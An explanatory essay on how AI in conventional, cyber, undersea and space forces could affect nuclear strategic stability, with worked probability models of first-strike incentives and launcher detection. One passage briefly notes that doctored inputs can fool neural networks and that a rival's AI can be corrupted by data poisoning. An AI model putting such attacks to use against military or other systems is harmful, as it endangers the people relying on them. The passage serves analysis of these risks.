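# How AI outside nuclear weapons affects strategic stability: new arenas of conflict and the risk of nuclear retaliation

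## What strategic stability means and where AI enters

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, even in a crisis, or to enter an arms race. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s and the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both acquiring the means to destroy each other within hours. Their central claim was that peace between such rivals depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. They had two countries in mind, but Greitens (2026), in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability*, counts nine nuclear powers today: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Militaries also have new ways to threaten nuclear forces, and artificial intelligence (AI) may improve many of them. Even without a role in nuclear weapons or launch decisions,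 AI could make conventional, cyber, undersea and space forces better at finding, blinding or disabling the forces a country would use to retaliate.

### A disputed term

Governments and scholars use "strategic stability" in very different senses. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, lists three, which he took from Edward Warner, a Pentagon representative at the talks on the New START arms treaty. The narrowest is that nobody has a reason to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. A broader one is that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other at all, and the broadest is that a region or the whole world is peaceful. Acton found that American officials mostly kept to the narrow sense, while Russian officials sometimes included the whole balance of conventional forces. Many Chinese scholars doubted that the term fitted a relationship as unequal as China's with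 the United States. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, concludes that no clear definition ever emerged, and asks whether stability is the right goal for a country that also wants to protect distant allies with nuclear threats.

The narrow use has official precedent. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) adopts it and notes how closely it follows a text that Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1990. In that text, the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (1990, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library), the two governments undertook to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, to favour weapons likely to survive one, and to put fewer warheads on each missile. (A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because one hit destroys all ten.) The narrow use also suits a question about AI because it focuses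 on the pressure to act before the other side does, which a new technology can change.

Crisis stability, as Acton defines it, exists when neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability exists when the same fear gives neither side a reason to build more or better weapons. Acton treats using weapons first and building more of them as the same reaction on different timescales. A government that doubts its forces would survive can fire them within minutes or days, raise their alert level within hours or days, redeploy existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. Each step may alarm the other side in turn. For example, sending mobile missiles out of their garrisons makes them safer but also looks like preparation to fire.

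Cold War experts generally equated crisis stability with "first strike stability", according to CISSM, the University of Maryland's centre for international security studies. First strike stability depends only on the capabilities of the weapons, such as how well silos withstand attack and how accurate missiles are. Acton considers it necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, because panic, bad advice and misreading can also push a government to fire. Analysts concentrated on the weapons partly because they could measure them. Analysts of AI face the same temptation, because detection ranges are easier to calculate than how frightened leaders will judge a situation.

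Critics have long objected that countries do not go to war over the survivability of missiles. Acton agrees, and claims only that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, fear of being hit first should not drive anyone to fire. He adds that a full account of strategic stability must now include conventional weapons that can destroy nuclear forces or stop their owner from operating them. AI becomes relevant to strategic stability through these weapons.

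### Striking back

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee it, as Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. A journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter any sane attacker, even one with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, replied that the bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the crater, each bomber would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

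Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side can do this well enough to escape retaliation, and both know it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, observed that counterforce fails today largely because an attacker struggles to find missiles on vehicles and in submarines and track them long enough to hit them. Part of the difficulty is sifting large amounts of data, which AI does well.

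The stability-instability paradox is the proposition that the more secure two rivals feel against nuclear war, the freer they feel to fight smaller wars. The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the classic statement of it in 1965, but Michael Krepon notes in *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that Snyder hedged, adding that one could argue precisely the opposite. The statistical evidence favours the paradox. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2015), Kroenig and Trager found that several measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. But the paradox may be a poor guide to particular wars. *Ignore the Paradox* (E-International Relations) calls it potentially misleading for the war in Ukraine.

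AI complicates the paradox, which holds only if the smaller war doesn't endanger nuclear forces. Once conventional weapons can reach those forces, even a limited war can threaten a state's ability to retaliate. Greitens leaves open whether this would strengthen or weaken the paradox.

### The chain that retaliation depends on

Wohlstetter described six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy its target despite shelters or evacuation. For the country under attack, these requirements form a sequence: warning, decision, order, surviving weapon, delivery.

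The first three links make up most of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The boundary between NC3 and other military systems is unclear. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, reports that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many ordinary military sensors and networks feed or could feed into them.

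Warning matters more when a country's weapons are vulnerable to a first strike. A country that expects to lose its missiles on the ground may adopt launch on warning, which means firing on sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead has landed. Its leaders might then have only minutes to decide. If a country is confident that its submarines would survive, it can wait to see whether the attack is real.

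Each type of weapon has its own weakness. A silo does not move, so an attacker knows where it is, and its safety depends on how well its concrete and steel withstand a near miss. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries a ballistic missile, has little armour and relies on moving to keep the enemy from knowing its position. A submarine is the hardest to find, but it may have to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and orders are hard to send through seawater. Bombers are easy targets at their bases and need warning to take off, and then they still face air defences. Wohlstetter found from the public record that American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, or about four percent of the time, although many people in the 1950s believed that a third of them were in the air at any time.

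Losses at each link in the chain of retaliation compound. If a country has 100 warheads, and half survive an attack, 90% of those receive the launch order, and 80% of those launched get through, then 36 arrive. An attacker can lower that figure at any link. Destroying a launcher removes only that launcher, but blocking the order could stop all of them from firing, unless the government has authorised local commanders in advance to fire on their own (pre-delegation). Strategists therefore worry about interference with command even when every weapon is safe.

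### Where AI touches the chain

An arena of conflict is a physical or digital setting in which rivals can harm each other. Five physical arenas matter here: land, sea, air, orbit and data centres. On land, AI helps find and track targets. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes drones that watch mobile launchers while algorithms combine the drones' images with other intelligence in near-real time. At sea, software could pick out a passing submarine's trace in data from sensors placed in advance at narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and uncrewed vessels could then shadow it. In the air, AI guides weapons. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) envisage swarms of stealthy, long-range autonomous craft that, with fast munitions and global surveillance,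 put even mobile missiles and submarines at some additional risk.

AI speeds up the analysis of satellite observations, which makes satellites more useful to an attacker and so more worth destroying. AI-dependent forces also rely on data centres for computing. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, suggest that an aggressor might do substantial harm by hitting data centres alone. They connect this with the "capability-vulnerability paradox", in which the digital technologies that make a military effective also give its enemies new targets.

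The digital arenas are networks, software, and the data that sensors and analysts rely on. Networks carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces, and AI-assisted hacking could cut those forces off from their leaders or degrade communications between them. AI can speed the search for software flaws that let intruders in, and AI programs have flaws of their own. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that doctored inputs could make neural networks misidentify things with high confidence, and that nobody had a full remedy. AI also makes deceptive data easier to produce. Shanahan warns of fabricated audio or video of leaders making statements in a crisis. An attacker could also corrupt the examples from which a rival's AI learns, which is called data poisoning.

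Many of these targets serve both nuclear and conventional forces. This sharing of sensors, networks, bases or weapons is called entanglement, and it means that an attack on one force may look like an attack on the other. A speaker at a 2017 meeting of the American Physical Society (APS) pointed out, for instance, that American missile defences rely heavily on sensors in space. Trinkunas and Lin observe that some of these sensors warn of both conventional and nuclear missiles. A military that blinds them to win a conventional battle also weakens its opponent's warning of nuclear attack.

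There are good reasons to doubt that AI would make any of these attacks succeed. Horowitz points out that locating a launcher is not enough to destroy it, because it moves while the report is being sent and the weapon is in flight. An attacker would have to solve that problem for every launcher at about the same time, against an opponent trying to hide them. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and communicate poorly. The defender can use AI too. Trinkunas and Lin suggest feeding false data to surveillance networks, so that an attacker can never be sure of having found everything, and replacing a few large satellites with many small ones. Faster detection of launches could also give leaders more time to think.

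### Being able to retaliate and choosing to

Discussions of AI and nuclear weapons often merge the question of whether the victim of an attack can still retaliate with the question of whether it would choose to. The chain mostly answers the first question. The answer to the second depends on what the victim believes has happened, what it expects next and what it stands to lose by waiting.

Trinkunas and Lin describe an attacker who expects a rival to hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even if the attack badly damaged the rival's nuclear forces. If the attacker is right, AI-enabled conventional weapons make nuclear retaliation less likely and the attack itself more tempting. But a government that foresees this can prepare to fire sooner by lowering its threshold for nuclear use, adopting launch on warning or delegating launch authority in advance. It would then have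 fewer weapons it could count on and be more ready to use them. Horowitz expects the least confident states to accept the most dangerous arrangements, and adds that the speed of AI-driven conventional war could push them the same way.

In classical theory, nuclear retaliation is the reply to a nuclear attack. But a country can also retaliate with a nuclear weapon after a cyberattack or a drone strike on its missiles, which makes it the first to use one. Most of the dangers that AI adds from outside nuclear command involve this second kind of retaliation.

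Strategists classify the routes to nuclear use by intention. Deliberate escalation is nuclear use that a government chooses for advantage. Inadvertent escalation is nuclear use provoked by acts not meant to provoke it, as when one side jams a satellite to protect its troops and the other concludes that a nuclear strike is coming. Accidental escalation results from error or loss of control, such as a faulty sensor or an unauthorised launch. A real case could fit more than one category, as when a false alarm persuades a leader that war has begun and the leader deliberately fires first.

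Something close to that nearly happened in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed had Petrov trusted the machine, though nobody knows what his superiors would have decided. Oko did not use machine learning, but the episode is relevant because the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate was intact and the danger lay entirely in the decision whether to use it. An adversary able to plant false data could create such a warning on purpose. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, could make the next watch officer less likely to doubt it.

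### What there is to go on

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether AI makes nuclear retaliation more likely. Theory identifies the pressures a government might feel but doesn't measure them. Engineering estimates show what sensors and weapons could do under stated assumptions, which deserve suspicion. When Wohlstetter's colleagues reviewed old claims about missiles and aircraft, they found large errors, almost all optimistic; the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. Tests of AI systems show what they can do in a laboratory or a trial. Wargames and surveys record how people respond to an imagined crisis. Shanahan calls such exercises "crucial, yet insufficient", since no simulation captures all of nuclear command in a real crisis. Actual attacks on nuclear forces and warning systems also provide evidence, but only from a handful of particular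 circumstances. Official doctrine shows what a government wants its rivals to believe.

Horowitz judges that the evidence cannot yet settle the dispute between those who expect AI to undermine stability and those who do not. Designers of AI for missile warning also have few real cases to learn from, so they must train it on simulated attacks. Nuclear-armed states have confronted each other many times, but Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* notes that no such confrontation has ended in a nuclear exchange. None of the six can therefore be checked against a real case of nuclear retaliation.

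## Theories of why a threatened arsenal might be used

There has been no case of nuclear retaliation to study, so strategists have had to reason about what a frightened government would do. The best-known attempt is the American economist Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), also a chapter of *The strategy of conflict* (1980). Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both may prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he suspects that the other is about to, or that the other expects him to.

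### Fear of the other side's fear

A simple version of the argument needs three numbers. Peace costs a country nothing. Striking first costs it F, which is mostly the damage from whatever the enemy can still fire back. Suffering a first strike costs it S. A country that strikes pays F for certain. A country that waits pays S only if the attack comes, so if it puts the chance of attack at p, waiting costs p × S on average. Striking is the cheaper choice when

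p > F/S.

If F is 80 and S is 100, the threshold is 0.8, so striking first makes sense only if a government is more than 80% sure it will be attacked. If drones and image-reading software let the government destroy many more of the enemy's missiles on the ground, the enemy has fewer left to retaliate with, F falls to 30, and the threshold falls to 0.3. A suspicion that was once too weak to justify a first strike is now strong enough, even though the enemy's intentions have not changed. AI on the enemy's side could also raise S, but not by much if S already means the destruction of the country.

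The enemy can also work out that its missiles have become easier to destroy and that its rival's threshold for attacking has dropped. It therefore thinks an attack more likely and its own threshold easier to reach, which gives its rival more to fear in turn. Suppose each side starts with a 10% estimate of the chance of attack and, at every revision, adds to that 10% half of the other's latest figure. The estimates rise to 15%, then 17.5%, and level off at 20%, too low to trigger an attack at a threshold of either 30% or 80%. If each side adds three-quarters of the other's figure instead, the estimates pass 30% at the fourth revision and approach 40%, so two countries with thresholds of 80% would stay at peace but two with thresholds of 30% would not.

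Schelling found that two coolly calculating governments would not spiral like this. In his game, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and falling victim to surprise at −0.5. (The inequality above is a special case of the rule he derived.) Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 20% for both, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking only 0.4, so both hold back, and thinking about the 20% doesn't make it grow. Once either side's chance exceeds 50%, both attack. For example, if one country's chance is 80% and the other's 20%, the steadier country attacks in self-defence. The erratic one would have preferred to wait, but it can see the attack coming and attacks too. Either both sides attack or neither does, with no gradual slide from one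 outcome to the other.

A spiral needs something this game leaves out, such as nerves or a warning system that makes mistakes. A frightened householder is more likely to shoot, and his visible fright frightens the burglar. A warning system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and on a fixed budget a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A government that grows more worried will sensibly demand less evidence before it fires, which makes it more likely to fire by mistake. Its rival notices and lowers its own standard of evidence. Both are then in more danger than before, even though each has calculated correctly.

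Schelling concluded from this that two rivals with equal chances of deliberate attack, and obliged to have identical warning systems, would do best with none, provided that even a successful surprise attack was worse than peace. He also concluded that a country might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, much as one of two distrustful business partners might buy the other a padlock for their shared vault. But he cautioned that some improvements in warning could lead both sides to accept more false alarms. AI that reads sensor data faster and more accurately could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on how governments change their standards of evidence once they have it.

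The inequality follows from its assumptions. Whether AI has lowered any country's F is an engineering question, but p is a leader's guess about other leaders and cannot be calculated. Leaders may not act on such calculations, though wargames offer some evidence on when players pre-empt.

### How much an attacker must destroy

F depends on how much of the enemy's arsenal survives. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the attacker's chance per weapon rises to 99%, the chance that none survives rises to about 37%. AI that slightly improves surveillance could therefore help an attacker a great deal, but only if the attacker was already very likely to destroy each weapon.

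There could also be a small chance, say 5%, that one shared failure disables all 100 weapons at once, for example because the launch order never gets out.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance of no retaliation, with a 5% shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | effectively zero | 5% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 40% |
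| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 91% |

At 95% per weapon, the shared failure makes a successful disarming attack about nine times as likely. More weapons don't remove this risk, because doubling the arsenal to 200 cuts the 0.6% to less than 0.01% but leaves the 5% unchanged. This is why strategists worry about command networks. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that much of the literature assumes a secure second strike is easy to obtain, and that weaknesses in command undermine this assumption.

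The 5% figure is invented, and even the government that runs the network would struggle to establish the true one. A shared failure would also have to last to prevent retaliation. If communications came back after an hour and the weapons had survived, the country could still retaliate, so an attacker would have to disable the network and then destroy the weapons before anyone restored communications. Backup radios and advance authority for local commanders also lower the figure, though advance authority raises the risk of unauthorised launch.

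Shared failures can also affect the attacker. If a single algorithm analyzes all the surveillance images, a new kind of camouflage may fail everywhere or work everywhere. If failures are independent, a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons gives only a 0.6% chance of destroying them all. In the extreme case, where all the strikes succeed or fail together, that chance is 95%, with a 5% chance of destroying none. Estimates of how well AI can find missiles or submarines usually concern one target at a time, so they don't show how correlated the failures would be.

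An attacker may not need to destroy every missile. Schelling supposed that a defender needs 100 surviving missiles to punish an attack, and that each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. The attacker must then fire just over 200 missiles against a defender with 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800, because it has to aim several missiles at each target in the larger arsenals. Large arsenals were therefore safer than small ones. But if AI-guided weapons each had a 90% chance, the attacker would need about 330 against 400 missiles and about 780 against 800, fewer than one per target. Adding missiles would then increase the defender's safety much less than in Schelling's example.

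Nobody can calculate how many surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. If an attack destroys 95% of the 100 weapons on average, five survive, and five warheads hitting five cities might be more than any attacker would accept. In that case, F is still close to S, and losing 95% of the arsenal would barely change the attacker's threshold.

### One attack, two readings

When nuclear and conventional forces are entangled, an attack may threaten nuclear forces unintentionally, a possibility not considered so far. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) examines the possible consequences. Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are fighting a conventional war, and A has satellites that detect both nuclear and conventional missile launches. B blinds the satellites so that its conventional missiles can get through. A loses part of its warning of nuclear attack and can't be sure why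 B did it.

*Escalation through Entanglement* distinguishes three routes from there to nuclear use. In the first, ordinary crisis instability, A fears for the survival of its nuclear forces and feels pressure to fire while it can. In the second, "misinterpreted warning", A takes the loss of its satellites as preparation for a nuclear strike. In the third, which Acton called the "damage-limitation window", A thinks nuclear war is likely and hopes to reduce the harm by shooting down B's missiles or destroying them before launch. It needs its sensors for that, so it feels pressure to act before it loses more of them. Only the first route requires A's arsenal to be vulnerable, so even a country with perfectly safe submarines could take the other two.

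An attack on the satellites should alarm A more in peacetime than during a conventional war. Suppose A puts the chance of an imminent nuclear strike at 2% and believes that B would certainly blind the satellites before launching one. If a conventional war is under way and there was a 50% chance that B would blind them even without planning a nuclear strike, the attack should raise A's estimate to only about 4%. In peacetime, if that chance was only 1%, the estimate should rise to about 67%, which is below a threshold of 80% but more than double a threshold of 30%.

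NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* argues that each side will consider cyber or anti-satellite attacks on the other's command systems early in a crisis. An attack that is reversible or confined to one region shows the adversary that the attacker is willing to run risks, without the public or other countries noticing, and it brings a military advantage if fighting follows. AI makes these attacks more tempting by making sensors and networks more valuable in conventional war. It may also create more ambiguous cases, since a spying program in a command network can look like preparation for sabotage.

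Part of this argument is plain logic. As Acton (2019) pointed out in *For Better or for Worse*, damage to a shared command system is damage to nuclear command. The rest depends on which systems are shared, something governments partly conceal, and on how the victim would interpret the damage. In *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov argued that politicians and military experts, in Russia and elsewhere, underestimated the danger because they firmly believed that any escalation would be deliberate. That belief is also worrying because an officer who holds it will tend to see the other side's accidents as deliberate.

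### Wars that a third party starts

A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party provokes between two nuclear powers. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction without being changed by it. During the Cold War, people worried that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. Schelling noted that this could happen if someone committed "an overt act of ambiguous authorship" while the two already suspected each other. He credited the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns with working out the details in 1959.

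Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, acknowledges that many people considered the idea of catalytic nuclear war unworkable, but thinks digital technology has made it more plausible. A companion article, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (2021), opens with an incident from 2016, when a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

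For such a trick to end in nuclear war, four things have to happen. First, the third party must deceive one nuclear power, with a false report or by breaking into its early-warning system. Second, the victim must blame the wrong country. Third, it must use force, or visibly prepare to, before anyone corrects the mistake. Fourth, the accused country, which knows it did nothing, must conclude that the victim is the aggressor and respond with nuclear weapons. The 2016 incident stopped after the second step, with a threatening tweet.

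AI mainly affects the first two steps. It makes forgeries easier to make and more convincing, and Johnson expects it to help less capable groups attack early-warning satellites and radars, which he thinks is probably beyond them now. The last two steps depend on governments. If each of the four steps had an independent one-in-five chance of success, the plot would succeed about once in 600 attempts. But the chances rise together in a crisis, when rivals are ready to believe the worst and have little time to check. A plotter would therefore do better to wait for a crisis than to try to create one.

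No catalytic nuclear war has occurred, and there is little evidence that AI makes one more likely. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes the wider discussion of AI and deterrence as largely speculative, since nobody has yet seen how AI affects a real nuclear crisis. It also describes a case in which a non-state group hacks a country's nuclear command under a false flag and the country deliberately retaliates. Safeguards against unauthorised launch would not prevent this, because the launch would be authorised.

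### An attacker who expects hesitation

The inequality also shows why an attacker using only conventional weapons might count on its victim to hesitate, a possibility Trinkunas and Lin raised. In a nuclear attack, S is the devastation of the country. When conventional missiles destroy remote silos and launchers, S is the loss of the arsenal, which is grave, but the attack may kill few civilians. If S is 40, and firing the remaining weapons would bring nuclear devastation in return, so that F is 100, then F/S is 2.5. No probability can exceed 1, so on these figures the victim should never fire, however sure it is that more attacks are coming.

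If the victim's leaders expect invasion or overthrow once their weapons are gone, they might put S at 150, which would make the threshold about 0.67. An attacker who wants them to hesitate must therefore convince them that the war will stop at disarmament. That promise is hard to make credible because the attack destroys the victim's only means of enforcing it.

The overall risk of nuclear retaliation depends on the chance that someone attacks the arsenal and the chance that the victim then responds with nuclear weapons, which move in opposite directions. Suppose that in the age of nuclear counterforce the chance of an attack was 1% and the chance of a nuclear response was 90%, for an overall risk of 0.9%. Conventional weapons with AI guidance might cut the chance of a nuclear response to 30%. If an attack becomes ten times as likely because the attacker fears retaliation less, the overall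 risk rises to 3%. If it becomes only twice as likely, the risk falls to 0.6%. With these numbers, attacks must become more than three times as likely before the overall risk rises, and we can't tell from theory alone which case is closer to the truth.

A victim that sees the problem coming might try to make its threat believable again by lowering its threshold for nuclear use or delegating launch authority. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that it might also plan for nuclear pre-emption. They add that rivals can't tell how dangerous the new technologies will be because they are not yet fully in service, and that this uncertainty alone may push governments towards riskier doctrines. Each of these responses raises the second quantity, and several also raise the risk of launch by mistake, which neither quantity includes.

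Schelling described another way to make use of a threat that isn't believable. If a passenger threatens to capsize a boat and drown everyone in it, himself included, nobody will believe him, but he becomes harder to ignore if he starts rocking it. Similarly, a government that would never choose nuclear war can still put pressure on its opponent by doing things that make war a little more likely. A 1% risk of war each week adds up to nearly 10% over ten weeks. A country that had lost confidence in its arsenal might resort to this tactic, for instance by dispersing weapons to local commanders in a crisis.

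Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, uses this reasoning to argue against the view that nuclear stalemate reliably keeps smaller wars limited. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that better brakes wouldn't make the game of Chicken safer, because drivers would go faster to cause the same fright. Johnson expects governments to treat AI in nuclear command the same way, taking bigger risks until the danger feels as great as before. He illustrates the argument with fictional scenarios of a war over Taiwan but doesn't present them as proof.

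### Reasons to doubt the danger

Trinkunas and Lin cite the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who doubts that emerging technology will outweigh politics and geopolitics as a cause of nuclear war. The inequality partly supports his view. British and French leaders presumably see almost no chance of a nuclear attack by the other, so it would make little difference if either learned to track the other's submarines. If p is one in a thousand, the threshold can fall from 0.8 to 0.3, or even to 0.01, and p will still be below it. The technology matters only between governments that already fear each other, and only if their estimate of p comes close to the threshold.

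Kroenig's objection is less persuasive if technology itself increases the fear. A government that builds the means to disarm its rival gives that rival a reason to doubt its intentions, whatever they were before. He and more alarmed analysts may therefore disagree mainly about how much of p comes from weapons and how much from quarrels over territory, allies and status. Settling this would take historical evidence, and most of the disarming technologies in dispute are too new to have produced any.

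A second doubt about "use them or lose them" is that leaders who are about to lose nuclear weapons have choices besides firing them. They can disperse or hide the weapons, issue a warning, strike back with conventional forces, or rely on submarines that the attack can't reach. Losing some weapons is also much less bad than starting a nuclear war. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders generally want to avoid tying their hands over escalation, and that countries already plan for conventional wars that go badly and quickly. In Schelling's burglar example, the householder also has less reason to shoot first if he knows that the burglar might have wet ammunition, or might not shoot even when he should. Such restraint is least dependable in a country with few weapons and no secure submarines, which could lose its whole arsenal in a day.

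Horowitz places more weight on confidence. States that are sure of their second strike have little need for AI that adds speed or endurance but reduces reliability. He thinks this may explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia, with weaker conventional forces, has taken an interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. North Korea and Pakistan might be more tempted to use such AI. But AI-enabled surveillance, hacking and submarine tracking would erode states' confidence in their second strike, and could do so even if they worked poorly, because a government acts on what it believes its rival can do.

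Those beliefs may be wrong in a predictable way. Horowitz suggests that people trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. He illustrates the first stage with an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not report, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. His example of the second stage is Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading ones were available.

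A government in the first stage underestimates F in the inequality. It believes its algorithms have found every launcher, and it takes risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid. A government in the second stage overestimates F and holds back from an attack that might have succeeded, so its misplaced distrust keeps the peace. Distrust has a different effect in early warning, where a government could ignore a good algorithm's correct report that an alarm is false. Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous. But his curve is only a conceptual model, and he notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a cycle of inflated hopes and disappointment. The first stage could also begin again with each new generation of AI.

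AI may also help the defender more than the attacker, because a disarming strike fails if even a few weapons survive. If decoys and false signals cut the attacker's chance of destroying each of 100 weapons from 95% to 80%, the average number of survivors rises from five to 20, and the chance that none survives falls below one in a billion, as long as the failures are independent. Horowitz adds that uncrewed aircraft or submarines, able to stay out for months, could give a small nuclear power a more dependable second strike, if it were willing to trust machines with the weapons. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the United States could give up its land-based missiles. It would then have no vulnerable silos to protect by launching on warning.

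Protection of this kind deters only if the attacker knows it exists. A decoy that nobody suspects will save a launcher during an attack, but it doesn't raise the attacker's estimate of F beforehand. If the defender advertises its decoys, that estimate rises, but the attacker's engineers also learn what to train their algorithms to recognise. The defender may have to settle for disclosing that it uses decoys while keeping their appearance and locations secret.

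## Calculations of whether AI can find and destroy land-based missiles

To destroy an enemy's land-based missiles, an attacker must hit silos hard enough to destroy the missiles inside and find mobile launchers among ordinary traffic. Russia, China and North Korea have mobile launchers for their long-range missiles, while the United States has none. AI can help more with attacking mobile launchers than silos, so most of the debate is about mobile launchers.

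### From a sighting to a hit

Destroying a mobile launcher takes five steps: detecting an object, identifying it as a launcher, tracking it, passing its location to a weapon, and hitting it before it has moved too far. AI helps most with the first three. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Software could learn what launchers look like from existing pictures, many taken at parades in Beijing, and then search the backlog. He thought the area an attacker has to bombard might shrink by orders of magnitude as a result.

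The last two steps take time, and the launcher keeps moving. If it drives at 40 km/h after the attacker loses sight of it, ten minutes later it could be anywhere within 6.7 km, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the area is about 1,260 square kilometres, because tripling the delay multiplies the area by nine. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, give flight times of 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles, and of hours for cruise missiles aimed deep inside Russia or China.

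AI can shorten the delay before launch but not the missile's flight time. If an attacker needs 20 minutes to process a sighting and its missile flies for 25, a mobile launcher has 45 minutes to move and could be anywhere in about 2,800 square kilometres. Cutting the processing to one minute reduces the area to about 940 square kilometres. Also using a hypersonic glider, which Fetter and Sankaran expect to save about six minutes over 6,000 km, would reduce it to about 560 square kilometres, which is still several times the size of Paris.

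In practice, a launcher cannot drive in every direction. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need several to a dozen nuclear warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen for each one that can take different roads or drive off them. At a dozen each, destroying 100 launchers would take 1,200 of the 1,550 warheads that the New START treaty allowed each side to deploy.

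A conventional warhead has to land very close to the launcher, so the attacker cannot bombard the whole area and must know where the launcher is when the weapon arrives. The attacker could send the weapon new coordinates in flight, but the enemy might block the signal or use it to divert the weapon. Fetter and Sankaran report that this worry has kept the United States from equipping its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch. Armed drones overhead would remove most of the delay between finding a launcher and striking it. However, they cannot patrol another country's territory in peacetime, and in war they would have to survive its air defences. AI-guided conventional weapons therefore threaten mobile launchers most in small countries with weak air defences, and much less in Russia or China.

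### Telling launchers from trucks

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, correctly flags 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1% of similar trucks. In a country with 100 launchers and 10,000 such trucks, it would flag 95 launchers and 100 trucks. More than half of the alarms would be false because trucks outnumber launchers a hundred to one. The attacker would also not know where the five missed launchers are.

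A second look helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. If the attacker struck only what the program flagged both times, it would hit about 90 launchers and one truck, but it would miss about ten launchers instead of five. If it struck everything flagged at least once, it would miss fewer than one launcher on average but also attack about 200 trucks. An attacker who fears retaliation would presumably accept wasting weapons on trucks if it had enough weapons. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a launcher parked under a bridge during the first look may still be there during the second.

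If the defender adds 300 decoys that trigger the program as often as real launchers do, they produce 285 more alarms, for a total of 480, of which only about one in five is a launcher. If each alarm requires a dozen warheads, the attacker needs 5,760. The defender must crew the decoys and make them behave like real launchers, but they don't need missiles.

The defender can also disguise the launchers. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme of the 1980s to put a missile and its launcher inside a vehicle that looked exactly like a common semi-trailer truck. It would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks, even in the sharpest satellite pictures. They also suggest that generative AI could help the defender by producing realistic false radio traffic, and that a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

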